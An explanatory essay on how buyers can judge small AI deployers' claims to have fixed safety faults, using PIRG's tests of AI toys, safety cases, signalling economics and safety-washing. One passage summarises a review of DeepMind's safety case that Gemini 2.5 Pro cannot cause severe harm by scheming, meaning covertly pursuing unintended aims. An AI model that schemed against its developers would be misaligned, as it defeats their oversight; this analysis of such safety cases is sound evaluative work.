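# Evidence standards for small AI deployers' safety claims about their own systems

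## Small AI deployers and two repairs that turned out differently

A deployer is a company that puts an AI system into use under its own name. Small deployers sell products such as talking toys, companion apps and clinical tools. Most of them do not train the AI model inside, but pay a model supplier, such as OpenAI or Google, for access to its model over the internet. When someone finds a safety fault in one of these products, the deployer often makes a fix claim, a statement that the fault is gone, sometimes within days. Parents, hospitals, retailers and regulators then have to decide whether to believe the claim, usually with very little evidence. Evidence standards are the rules for deciding what a company should have to show them first.

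One consumer group tested some of the same toys in two consecutive years, before and after their makers promised to do better.

### What a small deployer controls

In a typical AI toy, a microphone picks up the child's words and software turns them into text. The company's server sends the text to the supplier's model along with standing instructions, for example that the user is five years old and that the toy must steer away from sex and violence. The model returns a reply, a filter may check it, and the toy speaks it aloud. Such instructions and filters are called guardrails, as is any other measure meant to stop a system from giving harmful output.

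The deployer controls nearly all of this chain except the middle. It writes the instructions, chooses the filter, and decides whether to keep logs and for how long. Curio, which makes a talking rocket called Grok, keeps transcripts of children's conversations for up to 90 days. The deployer also decides whether parents can set an age. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) examined three toys for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG). Curio's rocket and the small robot Miko 3 have an age setting, but the teddy bear Kumma, made by the Singapore company FoloToy, had none at the time. Basic design choices can matter as much as filters. Miko 3 appeared to keep no information from one prompt to the next, which probably made it a duller companion but gave conversations fewer ways to drift toward harmful topics.

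The deployer does not control the model. The supplier decides what goes into its training and holds the weights, the numbers set in training that shape every reply. The supplier also decides when to update or withdraw the model, so a toy's behavior can change without anyone altering the toy itself. *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* (Pendley, 2026) warns, "The bear you buy in November may change by February."

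Suppliers leave much of the safety work to deployers. OpenAI told PIRG that its policies require companies using its models to "keep minors safe", that it offers them some tools for detecting harmful content, and that it monitors its services for violations. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy companies had to use those tools, or whether they did. Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that FoloToy did not use them and told PIRG it had built its own moderation system. Becoming a deployer is also easy. According to da Costa in *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, a March 2026 PIRG report found that major suppliers asked toy developers for little more than an email address and a credit card, and PIRG's researchers built teddy-bear chatbots in 15 minutes. Buyers can therefore learn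 almost nothing about a toy's guardrails from seeing a well-known supplier's name on the packaging.

### Why one conversation settles little

A language model writes its reply one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. An unlikely pick near the start can lead to a different reply. A toy asked twice where the knives are may change the subject the first time and name a kitchen drawer the second. Murray and colleagues found in their own tests that the same question did not always get the same answer.

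A deployer can often turn the randomness down, but the input also varies. Children phrase things in their own ways, and speech recognition makes mistakes. Miko 3 sometimes recognized its own name as "CS GO", the short title of a shooting game for players 17 and over, and then produced remarks about the game. The model also receives the earlier conversation with each new question, so the same question is a different input in the fortieth minute than in the first. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

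Suppose a toy gives a harmful reply in one out of ten long conversations. A parent who has one long conversation with it will see nothing wrong 90 percent of the time, and a tester who has five will see nothing wrong about 59 percent of the time (0.9^5). A bad conversation is more informative than a good one because it proves the fault exists, but it doesn't show how common the fault is. That requires a failure rate, which is the share of outputs or conversations that contain a defined failure.

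### Kumma

For its November 2025 report, PIRG bought four AI toys, each for less than $200. One could not stay connected to the internet, so the researchers tested only Kumma, Curio's rocket and Miko 3. They asked each toy a list of questions on topics such as sex, drugs, violence and where to find dangerous objects. They asked these questions at the very start of a conversation and again during a longer one of ten minutes to an hour. No children took part, but experts in developmental psychology reviewed the approach. Murray and colleagues did not state how many conversations they held and described their results as "simply a sample", so the report contains no failure rate.

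Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to dodge sensitive questions, though Kumma did so less reliably than the others. Kumma named likely places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, often while advising the child to ask an adult. In longer conversations, its guardrails failed completely. The bear discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up ones the researchers had not mentioned. The researchers conceded that a child was unlikely to ask such questions in the way they had, but they were surprised by how readily the toy continued and how it escalated.

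Owners could choose which model ran the bear. According to the report, the directions for finding knives and the sexual conversations came from the default, OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came after the researchers switched to a model from the French company Mistral. Landymore, in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market*, attributed the knife directions to Mistral too, which would make the default look safer than it was.

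Before the report, FoloToy's website made no claim of robust guardrails, whereas Curio's app assured parents that its toys "don't discuss adult themes, violence, politics or other sensitive subjects". After the report, FoloToy suspended sales of all its products and told PIRG that it was carrying out a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit". According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, the bear was still on sale for $99 on FoloToy's website after the suspension was announced. OpenAI, meanwhile, cut off FoloToy's access to its models for breaking its rules on protecting minors.

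Before the end of the month, FoloToy announced that it had begun restoring sales "after a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules". It said it had upgraded its content moderation and child-safety safeguards and deployed enhanced safety rules through its cloud system. The statement, as Landymore reported it, included no number of test conversations, no failure rate from before or after the changes, and no indication of whether anyone had repeated PIRG's hour-long conversations. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, thought a week was rather short but added that "the real question is if the products perform better than before".

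It was unclear which model the repaired bear used. At the time of the website check, FoloToy was telling customers that Kumma ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese firm ByteDance. In the week when sales resumed, Futurism, a technology news site, opened the web portal where owners pick a model and found two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest, among the options. Its reporters concluded that OpenAI's suspension had already ended. *Knives, kinks, and shooters*, a blog post from the security company Kaspersky, gives a different account, in which FoloToy claimed to be switching to GPT-5.1 while OpenAI reported, when PIRG's study came out, that FoloToy's access remained revoked. These accounts may describe different days, or they may conflict.

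This matters because a repair to an AI product is specific to a combination of model and guardrails. If FoloToy tested its new filters with one model and then shipped the bear with another, the results of that week's tests would not carry over. If the bear did behave better afterwards, the improvement might have come mostly from a newer model from the supplier rather than from FoloToy's filters. An outsider who did not know which model the bear used could not tell these cases apart.

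PIRG published a follow-up in December 2025, which is evidence about the repair only if PIRG tested Kumma again after the repair. According to FoloToy's website, PIRG did so and found the toy "better behaved" following the safety updates. If that is right, the follow-up repeated the test that exposed the fault, but the quoted result is weak evidence about the repair. "Better behaved" is a comparison with a very bad starting point, and FoloToy chose which words to quote.

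### Alilo

In the same follow-up, PIRG found a new failure in the Smart AI Bunny, a plastic rabbit that Alilo sells for children aged three and up. Its box carries the name of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. In one conversation, talk about the cartoon *Peppa Pig* and the film *The Lion King* led to a list of sexual fetishes. The bunny needed more coaxing than Kumma. Landymore wrote that it took about twenty minutes to reach sexual topics, compared with ten for the bear, though the ten-minute figure appears to come from Kumma's first test, not from the repaired version. That season, NBC News included the bunny among the five toys in *AI kids' toys talk about sex*, and WSB-TV found an Alilo toy's guardrails easy to get around.

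An Alilo spokesperson told NBC News that the company was "conducting a rigorous and detailed review and verification process", a statement that Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) repeats. Read strictly, this is only a promise to look into the matter, though a parent might easily have heard it as a claim that the problem was fixed. It included no end date, description of the tests or list of changes. PIRG does not seem to have learned later what Alilo changed, if anything, since it wrote the next year of "whatever fix Alilo put in place".

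### The tests of November 2026

In November 2026 PIRG published results for seven chatbot toys, including Kumma and the Alilo bunny. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats. The bunny gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, along with directions for finding knives, bleach, batteries and plastic bags. Filters on the bunny and a newcomer, the GoLabs AI Panda, became less reliable as conversations went on. PIRG said Alilo's fix "has proven insufficient". Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys PIRG had flagged.

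The Alilo result is firmer than the Kumma result. A fault that PIRG reported in December 2025 was still there, or had come back, eleven months later, and one conversation showing the fault is enough to establish that. The Kumma result rests on a sample of conversations, and Daily Voice doesn't say how many. In its favour, PIRG had no obvious motive to flatter a company it had embarrassed the year before. PIRG campaigns against these products, and Tangermann (2026) noted in *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* that PIRG's 2026 report warned families to stay away from AI toys altogether.

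Even if Kumma is much safer, the test cannot show that the week of work in November 2025 made it so. FoloToy may have revised its filters many times in the twelve months that followed, and the models on offer also changed. The bear's good result in 2026 is equally consistent with a sound repair in 2025 and a poor one that the company improved later.

A buyer in December 2025 had none of these later results. Both companies had used the word "rigorous", but FoloToy had also stopped sales for a short time, described its changes in a sentence or two, and received a mildly favourable comment from an outside tester. A careful buyer might have leaned towards FoloToy's bear for these reasons. Yet a company could halt sales for a week, rewrite a few instructions and ship a toy that still failed after half an hour of talk, while a company that gave a reporter one vague sentence could be doing thorough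 work in private. What evidence could the buyer have requested from FoloToy and Alilo to tell the two repairs apart?

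## What a safety claim asserts and what "fixed" means

Before asking for evidence, the buyer would have had to work out what each company was claiming. A safety claim is a statement, express or implied, that a system is safe or rarely fails. Different forms of claim need very different support, and one way to sort them is by what observation would prove each one false.

### Kinds of safety claim

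In November 2025 Curio described its guardrails as "meticulously designed to protect kids" in a statement carried by Michigan Public (2025). This is vague praise, like "committed to safety", and a buyer learns nothing from it about how the toy behaves. No recording of the toy rocket could refute it, since even a meticulously designed guardrail can fail.

A process claim is about what the company did. For example, FoloToy had promised a safety audit of Kumma. A later announcement that the audit had taken place would be false if FoloToy had done no audit or only a cursory one. It would be true even if the auditors had concluded that the bear could not be fixed.

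A true process claim can therefore leave a false impression. Suppose a company spends a week putting 2,000 questions to its toy, each at the start of a new conversation, and every reply is acceptable. It announces, truthfully, that it has completed a rigorous audit. Parents assume that the audit covered the kind of conversation their children have and conclude that the toy is safe to talk to for an afternoon, but its guardrails still fail after twenty minutes.

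The Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, answered critics of AI toys in much the same way. According to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), it said responsible companies' toys must meet "more than 100 strict federal safety standards and tests". Those include children's privacy law, but federal toy standards mostly cover physical hazards such as small parts, lead and flammable fabric. A toy could meet all of those standards and still explain how to light a match. A year later, Tangermann still described a "regulatory vacuum" around the industry's use of AI.

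An outcome claim is about the product's behavior, such as "the toy no longer talks about sex". A single recording can refute it, which makes it far more useful to a buyer. Adding a condition that nobody can check, such as "in normal use", weakens an outcome claim, but adding one that people can check improves it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only under particular constraints. A company that limits its claim to English conversations of up to an hour on a named model promises less, but a tester knows exactly how to try to refute it.

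A rate claim states how often a system fails. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, reported that 27 percent of the AI toy outputs in its testing were inappropriate for children. Someone could check that figure only by knowing what the testers counted as inappropriate and which questions they asked. Testers who look for failures will also find more of them than most children would. The rate also depends on the unit being counted. If 99 percent of a toy's replies are acceptable and failures occur at random, a child who hears 100 replies in an afternoon has a 63 percent chance of hearing at least one bad one (1 − 0.99^100).

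Claims of absence use words like "never", "zero" and "100 percent safe". One counterexample refutes such a claim, and no finite number of tests can prove it. A hiring tool with "zero bias" would have to treat every applicant fairly, including future ones. The seller would also have to choose a measure of bias, because a system can pass one measure and fail another. A company that builds on a language model can almost never justify a claim of absence, since a harmful reply may be very unlikely but is rarely impossible.

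Companies also make implied claims. "Ages 3+" on a box implies that the toy's conversation suits a three-year-old, and that claim is false if the conversation doesn't. Some sellers seem willing to make contradictory claims about age. *Изнасилования, массовые казни и возрастной ценз от трех лет* (Antipov, 2026) reports that campaigners looking through Amazon's AI toys found products with an age of three and up in the name and 16 to 18 in the specifications.

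### Contixo's plush cat

The Pixie-Paw, a $159.99 plush cat, shows how hard the sorting can be. NBC News bought one on Amazon, along with two other AI toys, for an investigation published in November 2026. Contixo had advertised the cat for "storytelling, learning & safe roleplay", with parental controls that "ensure a safe, customizable environment". NBC's testers asked it about historical crimes, including the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar and the 1940 Katyn massacre, in which Soviet forces shot Polish prisoners. The cat described killings and sexual violence in detail and, according to Tangermann, defined gang rape. The testers were adults, and Antipov notes that the published results include no such conversation with a child.

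The case for calling "safe roleplay" false depends as much on the implied claim about age as on the word "safe". An encyclopedia contains much the same facts as the cat's answers, which were unsafe because Contixo aimed the cat at children as young as three. Contixo could argue that the testers raised the subjects, that the cat was giving a history lesson and that nobody was roleplaying. Another of its headings, "soft, safe & giftable", is even more ambiguous. The text beneath it is mostly about plush material, so the company could say that "safe" referred to the fabric.

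The line about parental controls is easier to test. "Ensure" makes it a guarantee, so a single harmful conversation with the controls on would refute it, though Tangermann does not report whether the testers had switched them on. Contixo also wrote that the cat ran on ChatGPT technology from OpenAI. That claim is about a component and may well be true, although Antipov could not establish which version of the model the cat used. A parent might easily have taken it to mean that the cat's safeguards were as good as those of the ChatGPT they used themselves.

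If Contixo had written that the cat would not describe killing or rape to a child, even when asked, NBC's conversation would have disproved the claim.

Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the cat from their online stores after NBC contacted them, and Amazon followed. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* (2026) reports that by December 4 Amazon was removing most AI chatbot toys for children from its US marketplace. Removing the cat from stores does not repair the ones that families already own. Antipov points out that removal from a shop is not a recall, and found too little information to tell whether Contixo had changed the software.

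### The parts of a fix claim

A fix claim sounds like a single outcome claim, but it bundles several claims together, and some can be false while others are true. Take an imaginary company that makes a talking owl. After twenty minutes of a pretend cooking game, the owl tells the child which drawer holds the knives. The company announces that it has fixed the problem. In full, that means:

1. The company has described the fault. "Some inappropriate content" is too loose. A useful description has the detail of PIRG's finding about the GoLabs panda, which, as Daily Voice reports, produced "a detailed 10-point list" of places to look for knives.
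2. It has found the cause. The owl's server shortens long conversations by deleting the oldest text. The oldest text includes the safety instructions, so after twenty minutes the model no longer receives them.
3. It has made a change. The server now sends the instructions with every turn of the conversation.
4. The original failure no longer occurs. Testers have played the same cooking game again, many times, because the replies vary.
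5. Close variants do not occur. The owl does not direct a child to scissors or matches, or to knives during a camping game.
6. Nothing else has broken. A clumsy new filter on the word "pills" might make the owl change the subject when a child says she has swallowed some.
7. The repair lasts, including after the supplier next updates the model.

A company can truthfully announce that it has made a change and leave readers to assume the rest, as FoloToy did with Kumma. The search for a cause is especially easy to skip, because a fault can disappear before anyone finds out what caused it. If the supplier releases a more cautious model that week, the owl may pass its retest even though the server still deletes the instructions. The problem with knives could then return with the next model.

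### Correction, corrective action and effectiveness checks

Medical device makers have used similar distinctions for decades. Suppose the alarm on an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, fails to sound because a soldered joint has cracked. Replacing the circuit board is a correction, which removes the detected fault. Changing the soldering process so that joints stop cracking is a corrective action, which removes the cause. Counting alarm failures among the new pumps over the next six months is an effectiveness check.

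In the United States, these duties now come from ISO 13485:2016, an international standard that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) incorporated into its device regulations effective February 2, 2026, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*. Under the older rule, the FDA spelled out the requirements itself, according to NSF's *FDA QMSR* (2026). Both versions require a manufacturer to investigate causes, act on them, verify that the action does not make the device less safe, and check whether it worked. Preventive action, which deals with faults that have not happened yet, has its own clause in the standard. eLeaP's *The FDA's QMSR Deadline*, a software vendor's guide, warns that FDA inspectors may object to procedures that combine it with corrective action.

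The rules cover some clinical AI tools but not toys, though a toy buyer can still use the terms "correction" and "corrective action". If the owl's maker had only blocked the word "knife", that would have been a correction, and the owl would still have said where to find the scissors. Sending the safety instructions with every turn is a corrective action.

The analogy weakens when the fault lies in the model. The owl's maker was lucky to find the cause on its own server. If the cause had been in the model's weights, which a deployer usually cannot inspect, the company might never have learned why the model named the drawer. A deployer can then filter out such replies, but the model will still tend to produce them. Much of what deployers call a fix is, strictly, a correction of this kind, though it may still be a good one.

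Pump engineers also have a specification, so they can agree on whether an alarm sounded in time. The owl's maker has to write its own definition of a harmful reply, and its testers may disagree about whether "ask a grown-up to open the top drawer" meets it. A new soldering process also stays in place until the manufacturer changes it, whereas a supplier can alter a model without the deployer doing anything. ISO 13485 partly addresses this by requiring a device maker, where applicable, to get its supplier's written agreement to give notice before making changes that matter. A toy company that signed up with an email address and a credit card is unlikely to have negotiated such an agreement. One advantage AI products have over pumps is that a change on the company's server reaches every owl at once.

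### A safety case for the owl

Engineers in other industries have a method for setting out claims like these so that other people can attack them. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and it has since spread to aircraft, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The evidence might be test results or records. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim, and a critic looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step even if the evidence is genuine. A short case for the owl might run like this:

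- Claim: on model M, with the new server software, the owl tells children where to find dangerous household objects in fewer than 1 percent of English conversations lasting an hour.
- Step 1: the owl failed because the server deleted the safety instructions. Evidence: the instructions were missing in all eight conversations where it failed, and present throughout 40 long ones that went well.
- Step 2: the server now sends them every time. Evidence: a record of every message to the model during a week of testing.
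- Step 3: with the instructions in place, the owl rarely or never fails. Evidence: 300 hour-long test conversations, including the cooking game and variants of it, without a failure. If the true rate were 1 percent, so clean a run would happen only about 5 percent of the time.
- Step 4: the change did no harm elsewhere. Evidence: in 100 conversations where testers played a hurt or frightened child, the owl told the child to fetch an adult.
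- Step 5: children will talk to the owl much as the testers did. Evidence: the opinion of a child psychologist who read the test scripts.
- Step 6 (weakest link): the model will go on behaving as it did in the tests. Evidence: the supplier still offers model M under the same name.

The supplier may have changed the model even if its name is the same. The maker also has no information from the supplier about how reliably the model follows instructions over an hour. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that customers would benefit from component safety cases, which cover the underlying model and can be built into a customer's own case. It reports that developers of the most advanced models do not make these available. For their trial with a fictional robotics company, Barrett, Bloomfield and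 colleagues had to use a Google DeepMind document that they called only a "potential" component case.

The evidence that children will talk like the testers is weak too, but the maker can improve it on its own, for instance by comparing the test scripts with conversations that families agree to share. It has fewer options with the supplier's model. It can repeat the tests on a schedule and withdraw the claim whenever it learns that the model has changed.

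### The dispute over AI safety cases

Safety cases have been popular among AI researchers since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both written them into their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues think the field has adopted the name but not enough of the method. In one template, they found the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly above the evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The owl's maker would make the same mistake if it wrote "our owl is safe" above "300 clean conversations" without explaining how the conversations support the claim.

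Their larger objection is that AI researchers have mostly used the safety case to justify releasing a model that already exists, whereas safety engineers start the case with the first design decisions and maintain it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. Not crashing in tests is only part of the argument that they are safe. A case assembled at the end can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

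*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and others, identifies some of the same weaknesses in a real safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind's abstract called the model "almost certainly incapable" of this. The top claim in the diagram of the argument dropped both the "almost certainly" and the restriction to scheming, and said that the model "could not" cause severe harm. The reviewers also found no definition of severe harm, and could not tell whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools and guardrails.

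They then disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone needing to hide anything, and it cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. Their other example, a $460 million trading loss at Knight Capital in 2012, falls short of the $1 billion threshold they had set for severe harm. DeepMind had extended its conclusion to the model's immediate successors for four months but had set no measurable conditions for when it would lapse. The reviewers wanted explicit triggers for a reassessment, such as a model update, and the owl's maker needs such triggers for its weakest link.

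The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticize do not appear to have answered them directly. They could argue that advanced AI is too new for the old methods. Feakins and colleagues anticipate this defense and concede that many quantitative techniques will work poorly on such unpredictable systems, but they hold that identifying hazards and recording the remaining risk still work. DeepMind's reviewers were gentler and attributed the gaps to the state of the whole field. Their review also supports the method, because they could find the broken steps only after DeepMind had written them down and published them.

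The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more basic complaint. He thinks safety cases are bad for developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that the problems Greenblatt describes come from doing safety cases badly.

A small deployer cannot fully escape the objection about timing, because it writes the case for a fix after something has gone wrong, and usually while it wants to resume sales. It can partly answer the objection by keeping a hazard log, a running list of known dangers and what it has done about each, from the day it starts designing the toy. It should also state the residual risk, which is the risk left after the repair, and name the person who accepts it. For the owl, a manager would have to sign a statement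 accepting that the toy might tell a child where the knives are in up to one in a hundred hour-long conversations, and many managers would probably ask for more tests before signing.

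## Why an announcement alone proves little: signalling and safety-washing

The owl's maker could announce that the owl is fixed whether it had done all of this work or none of it. How much a buyer learns from the announcement depends on how likely the company would have been to publish it if the owl still told children where the knives are.

### How far an announcement should move a buyer

As an invented example, suppose 200 companies have each had a safety fault exposed in public, and 100 of them have fixed it. A buyer who knows nothing else about a company should give it a 50 percent chance of having fixed its fault. Of the 100 companies that fixed their fault, 95 announce it. Of the 100 that didn't, 90 issue the same statement, in many cases because they believe it. So 95 of the 185 announcements are true, and a company that makes one has a 51 percent chance of having fixed its fault,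 one point higher than the buyer's estimate without the announcement.

Suppose the chance that a product was repaired again starts at 50 percent, but an outsider now repeats the test that exposed each product's fault. Ninety of the repaired products pass. So do 20 of the unrepaired ones, because replies vary and the fault happened not to appear in the retest. A product that passed has an 82 percent chance of being repaired (90/110).

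This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to apply with odds. The buyer multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how often repaired products produce the evidence divided by how often unrepaired ones do. The ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, for the announcement and 90/20, or 4.5, for the retest. A more suspicious buyer, who began with a 20 percent chance that the product was repaired, would reach only 21 percent after the announcement and 53 percent after the retest.

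Who runs the retest matters too. Suppose the company tests its own product up to five times and publishes only a pass. If each try is independent, 67 of the 100 unrepaired products will pass at least once, along with nearly all the repaired ones. The chance that a product with a published pass has been repaired is then 60 percent instead of 82.

When nearly every company announces a fix, a missing announcement is much more informative than an announcement. In the same example, 15 of the 200 companies announced nothing, and only five of those had fixed their fault, so silence lowers the buyer's estimate of the chance that a company has fixed its fault from 50 to 33 percent.

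### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it, isn't bound by it, and can't have it checked. Cheap talk can still carry some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose response to the message affects them both. In the model, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into blocks and reveals only which block contains the truth. Messages are more informative when the two parties' interests are more alike.

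Another invented example shows where the blocks come from. Toys fall on a safety scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Parents want to trust a toy exactly as much as it deserves. The company wants 0.1 more trust than that, but no more, because badly disappointed parents return toys. The company can't credibly report exact figures, because if parents believed them, it would add 0.1 to each one, and parents would learn to discount them.

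A coarser message can inform parents. The company calls toys below 0.3 "fair" and the rest "good", and parents respond with trust of 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. For a toy at exactly 0.3, the company would like trust of 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so either word suits it equally. For any other toy, it does better with the honest word. If the company wanted 0.25 or more of extra trust, no dividing line would keep it honest, and parents would learn nothing from either word.

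A toy company that wants to resume sales before Christmas is probably in that position, since it wants parents to buy the toy whatever the facts are. A company that sells a clinical tool to a hospital and hopes to renew the contract for ten years has more to lose from being trusted too much, so the hospital can reasonably give the same statement a little more weight.

### Signals that cost something

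A company's claim is more informative when making it falsely would hurt the company. The economist Michael Spence built the theory of costly signals on this idea. In his standard example, an employer can learn something about a worker's ability from a university degree, even if the courses taught nothing useful, provided that less able people find a degree harder to get. A signal has to be harder for one kind of sender than for the other, or it can't be used to tell them apart.

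FoloToy lost a week of revenue when it suspended sales, but this did little to show whether its repair of Kumma had worked, because the company would have lost just as much if the repair had failed. Buyers would have learned more from a promise to keep the bear off the market until PIRG's testers could no longer get unsafe responses from it, because a company with a bad repair might have waited for months.

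A refund offer can also separate good repairs from bad ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the owl's maker has sold 10,000 owls at $100 each and promises a full refund to any family that records the owl naming a place to find knives. If the repair worked, perhaps 1 percent of families claim, which costs $10,000. If it didn't, 20 percent claim, which costs $200,000. If the offer brings in $50,000 of extra profit before refunds, it is profitable only for a company whose owl works. Legal penalties for false statements can have the same effect if companies expect to be caught.

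The refund offer shows only what the company believes, though. A maker that wrongly thinks it has repaired its owl will offer the refund too, because it doesn't expect the offer to be expensive.

### When silence is bad news

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with research that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in separate papers in 1981. They assumed that a seller can withhold information but cannot lie about it, as with an audited account or a recorded test. Under that assumption, a buyer should treat silence as bad news.

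Five hypothetical companies illustrate the unravelling argument. Their products fail in 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent of long conversations, and each company knows its own rate and could prove it at no cost. If all five stay silent, buyers can only assume the average, which is 15.2 percent. The three companies with lower rates then gain by publishing them. Buyers now know that the silent companies are the two worst, with an average of 30 percent, so the company at 20 percent publishes as well. Only the worst company is left, and buyers can infer its rate from its silence.

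*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of lifetime costs that favors one model. On this theory, a sensible customer also considers the charts the salesman didn't show. A deployer that publishes results from short conversations after a scandal about long ones invites the same suspicion.

For small deployers the argument often fails, because several of its conditions don't hold. One is that buyers must know the company has the information. Suppose five more companies in the same market have never measured their failure rates, and their products are on average as good as those of the other five. Buyers can't tell a company with no figure from one with a bad figure. If the 20 percent company also publishes nothing, the silent group averages about 19.4 percent, slightly better than its own figure, so it stays quiet. Buyers can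 partly fix this by asking a company directly whether it has measured its failure rate. A "no" is informative, and refusing to answer is harder to excuse than not publishing a figure.

Publishing also has to be cheap, because an honest company may stay silent if a proper test would cost more than the sales it would bring in. Buyers have to notice when information is missing, which a parent comparing boxes in a shop may not do. The information has to be checkable, because a published failure rate proves little if the company could have invented it.

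Brundage, Avin and colleagues took up this last condition in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report that grew out of an April 2019 workshop. Several of its main authors worked at OpenAI. They defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true people can assess using evidence and arguments. They observed that claims about AI development were often too vague to assess with the information available. One sample claim was a promise to act "in a way that aligns with society's interests", which no outsider could easily show to be false.

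Brundage and colleagues compared trust in AI developers with trust in air travel, which rests on laws, institutions and technology far more than on manufacturers' publicity about safety. Their proposals for AI included outside audits, red-teaming, rewards for people who report faults, shared records of incidents and audit trails. They also worried that competition might lead careful developers to cut corners if buyers could not tell them from careless ones, because they would be paying for safety work and getting nothing in return. They conceded that not every important claim can be verified and that verification alone would not make companies behave well.

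### Companies that reported their own violations

However, there is good evidence from pollution control that some self-reports accompany real improvement. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly, correct them and take steps to prevent a repeat. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under this Audit Policy between 1997 and 2003.

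Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, asked whether these facilities then became cleaner. They matched each one with facilities in the same industry that had reported nothing but had identical counts of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, including 688 that had reported themselves. They then compared how the yearly number of unusual toxic chemical releases, such as those from a ruptured tank, changed in the two groups.

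After reporting themselves, facilities had 20 percent fewer of these releases than expected from the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year in a sample that had averaged 1.7. Inspectors also visited them 17 percent less often. Almost all of the improvement came from facilities with clean records, where releases fell by 23 percent. Among facilities with recent violations or enforcement actions, releases fell by 7 percent, which could easily have been chance. The difference between the two groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.06). In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded more broadly that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance.

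The study was not a randomized experiment, and matching on past inspections cannot rule out that a manager who reports a violation may already be cleaning up for other reasons. The figures for toxic releases also came from the facilities' own mandatory reports. This doesn't obviously favor the result, because if closer internal checks led a facility to notice and record more leaks, the figures would understate its improvement.

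The companies may also have been admitting to little. *Big field, small potatoes* compared self-reported violations with those found by ordinary enforcement and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, more often concerning paperwork than emissions. Toffel and Short themselves noted that most studies had found little connection between self-regulation and measurable improvement.

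They thought the Audit Policy was different because using it was demanding. A facility had to maintain a system of internal checks and admit to a regulator that it had broken the law. A former EPA lawyer told them the agency tended to treat such an admission as a "red flag". By contrast, they thought signing a code of conduct was so easy that it didn't distinguish good companies from bad ones.

Claiming a fix after a scandal is much more like the code of conduct than the Audit Policy. PIRG had already exposed the problems with Kumma and the Alilo bunny, so neither company disclosed anything new by promising to investigate. A deployer would come closest to the Audit Policy by finding a fault nobody else knows about, publishing it and then letting an outsider check the repair. If the environmental findings carry over, a buyer should also look at the company's record before deciding how much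 weight to give the disclosure.

### What counts as safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting a company or product as safer than its conduct or evidence supports. It is similar to greenwashing, in which companies present themselves as kinder to the environment than they are. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues wrote about related accusations of "ethics washing" against AI developers whose principles did not match their behavior.

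The owl's maker could get into trouble with parents in several ways, only some of which are safety-washing. If it writes that it "puts little explorers first", that is puffery, praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. If it tests the repaired owl carefully and reports the result, but children then find a failure its testers missed, it has made an honest error. If it reports 300 invented test conversations to sell more owls, it has committed fraud.

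Suppose a company fills a web page with child-safety principles and a photograph of its consultant psychologist, but nobody on its staff has tried a conversation longer than five minutes with its AI system. Every sentence on the page may be true, and the company may be sincere. The page is still safety-washing, as is a truthful announcement of an audit that covered only short conversations.

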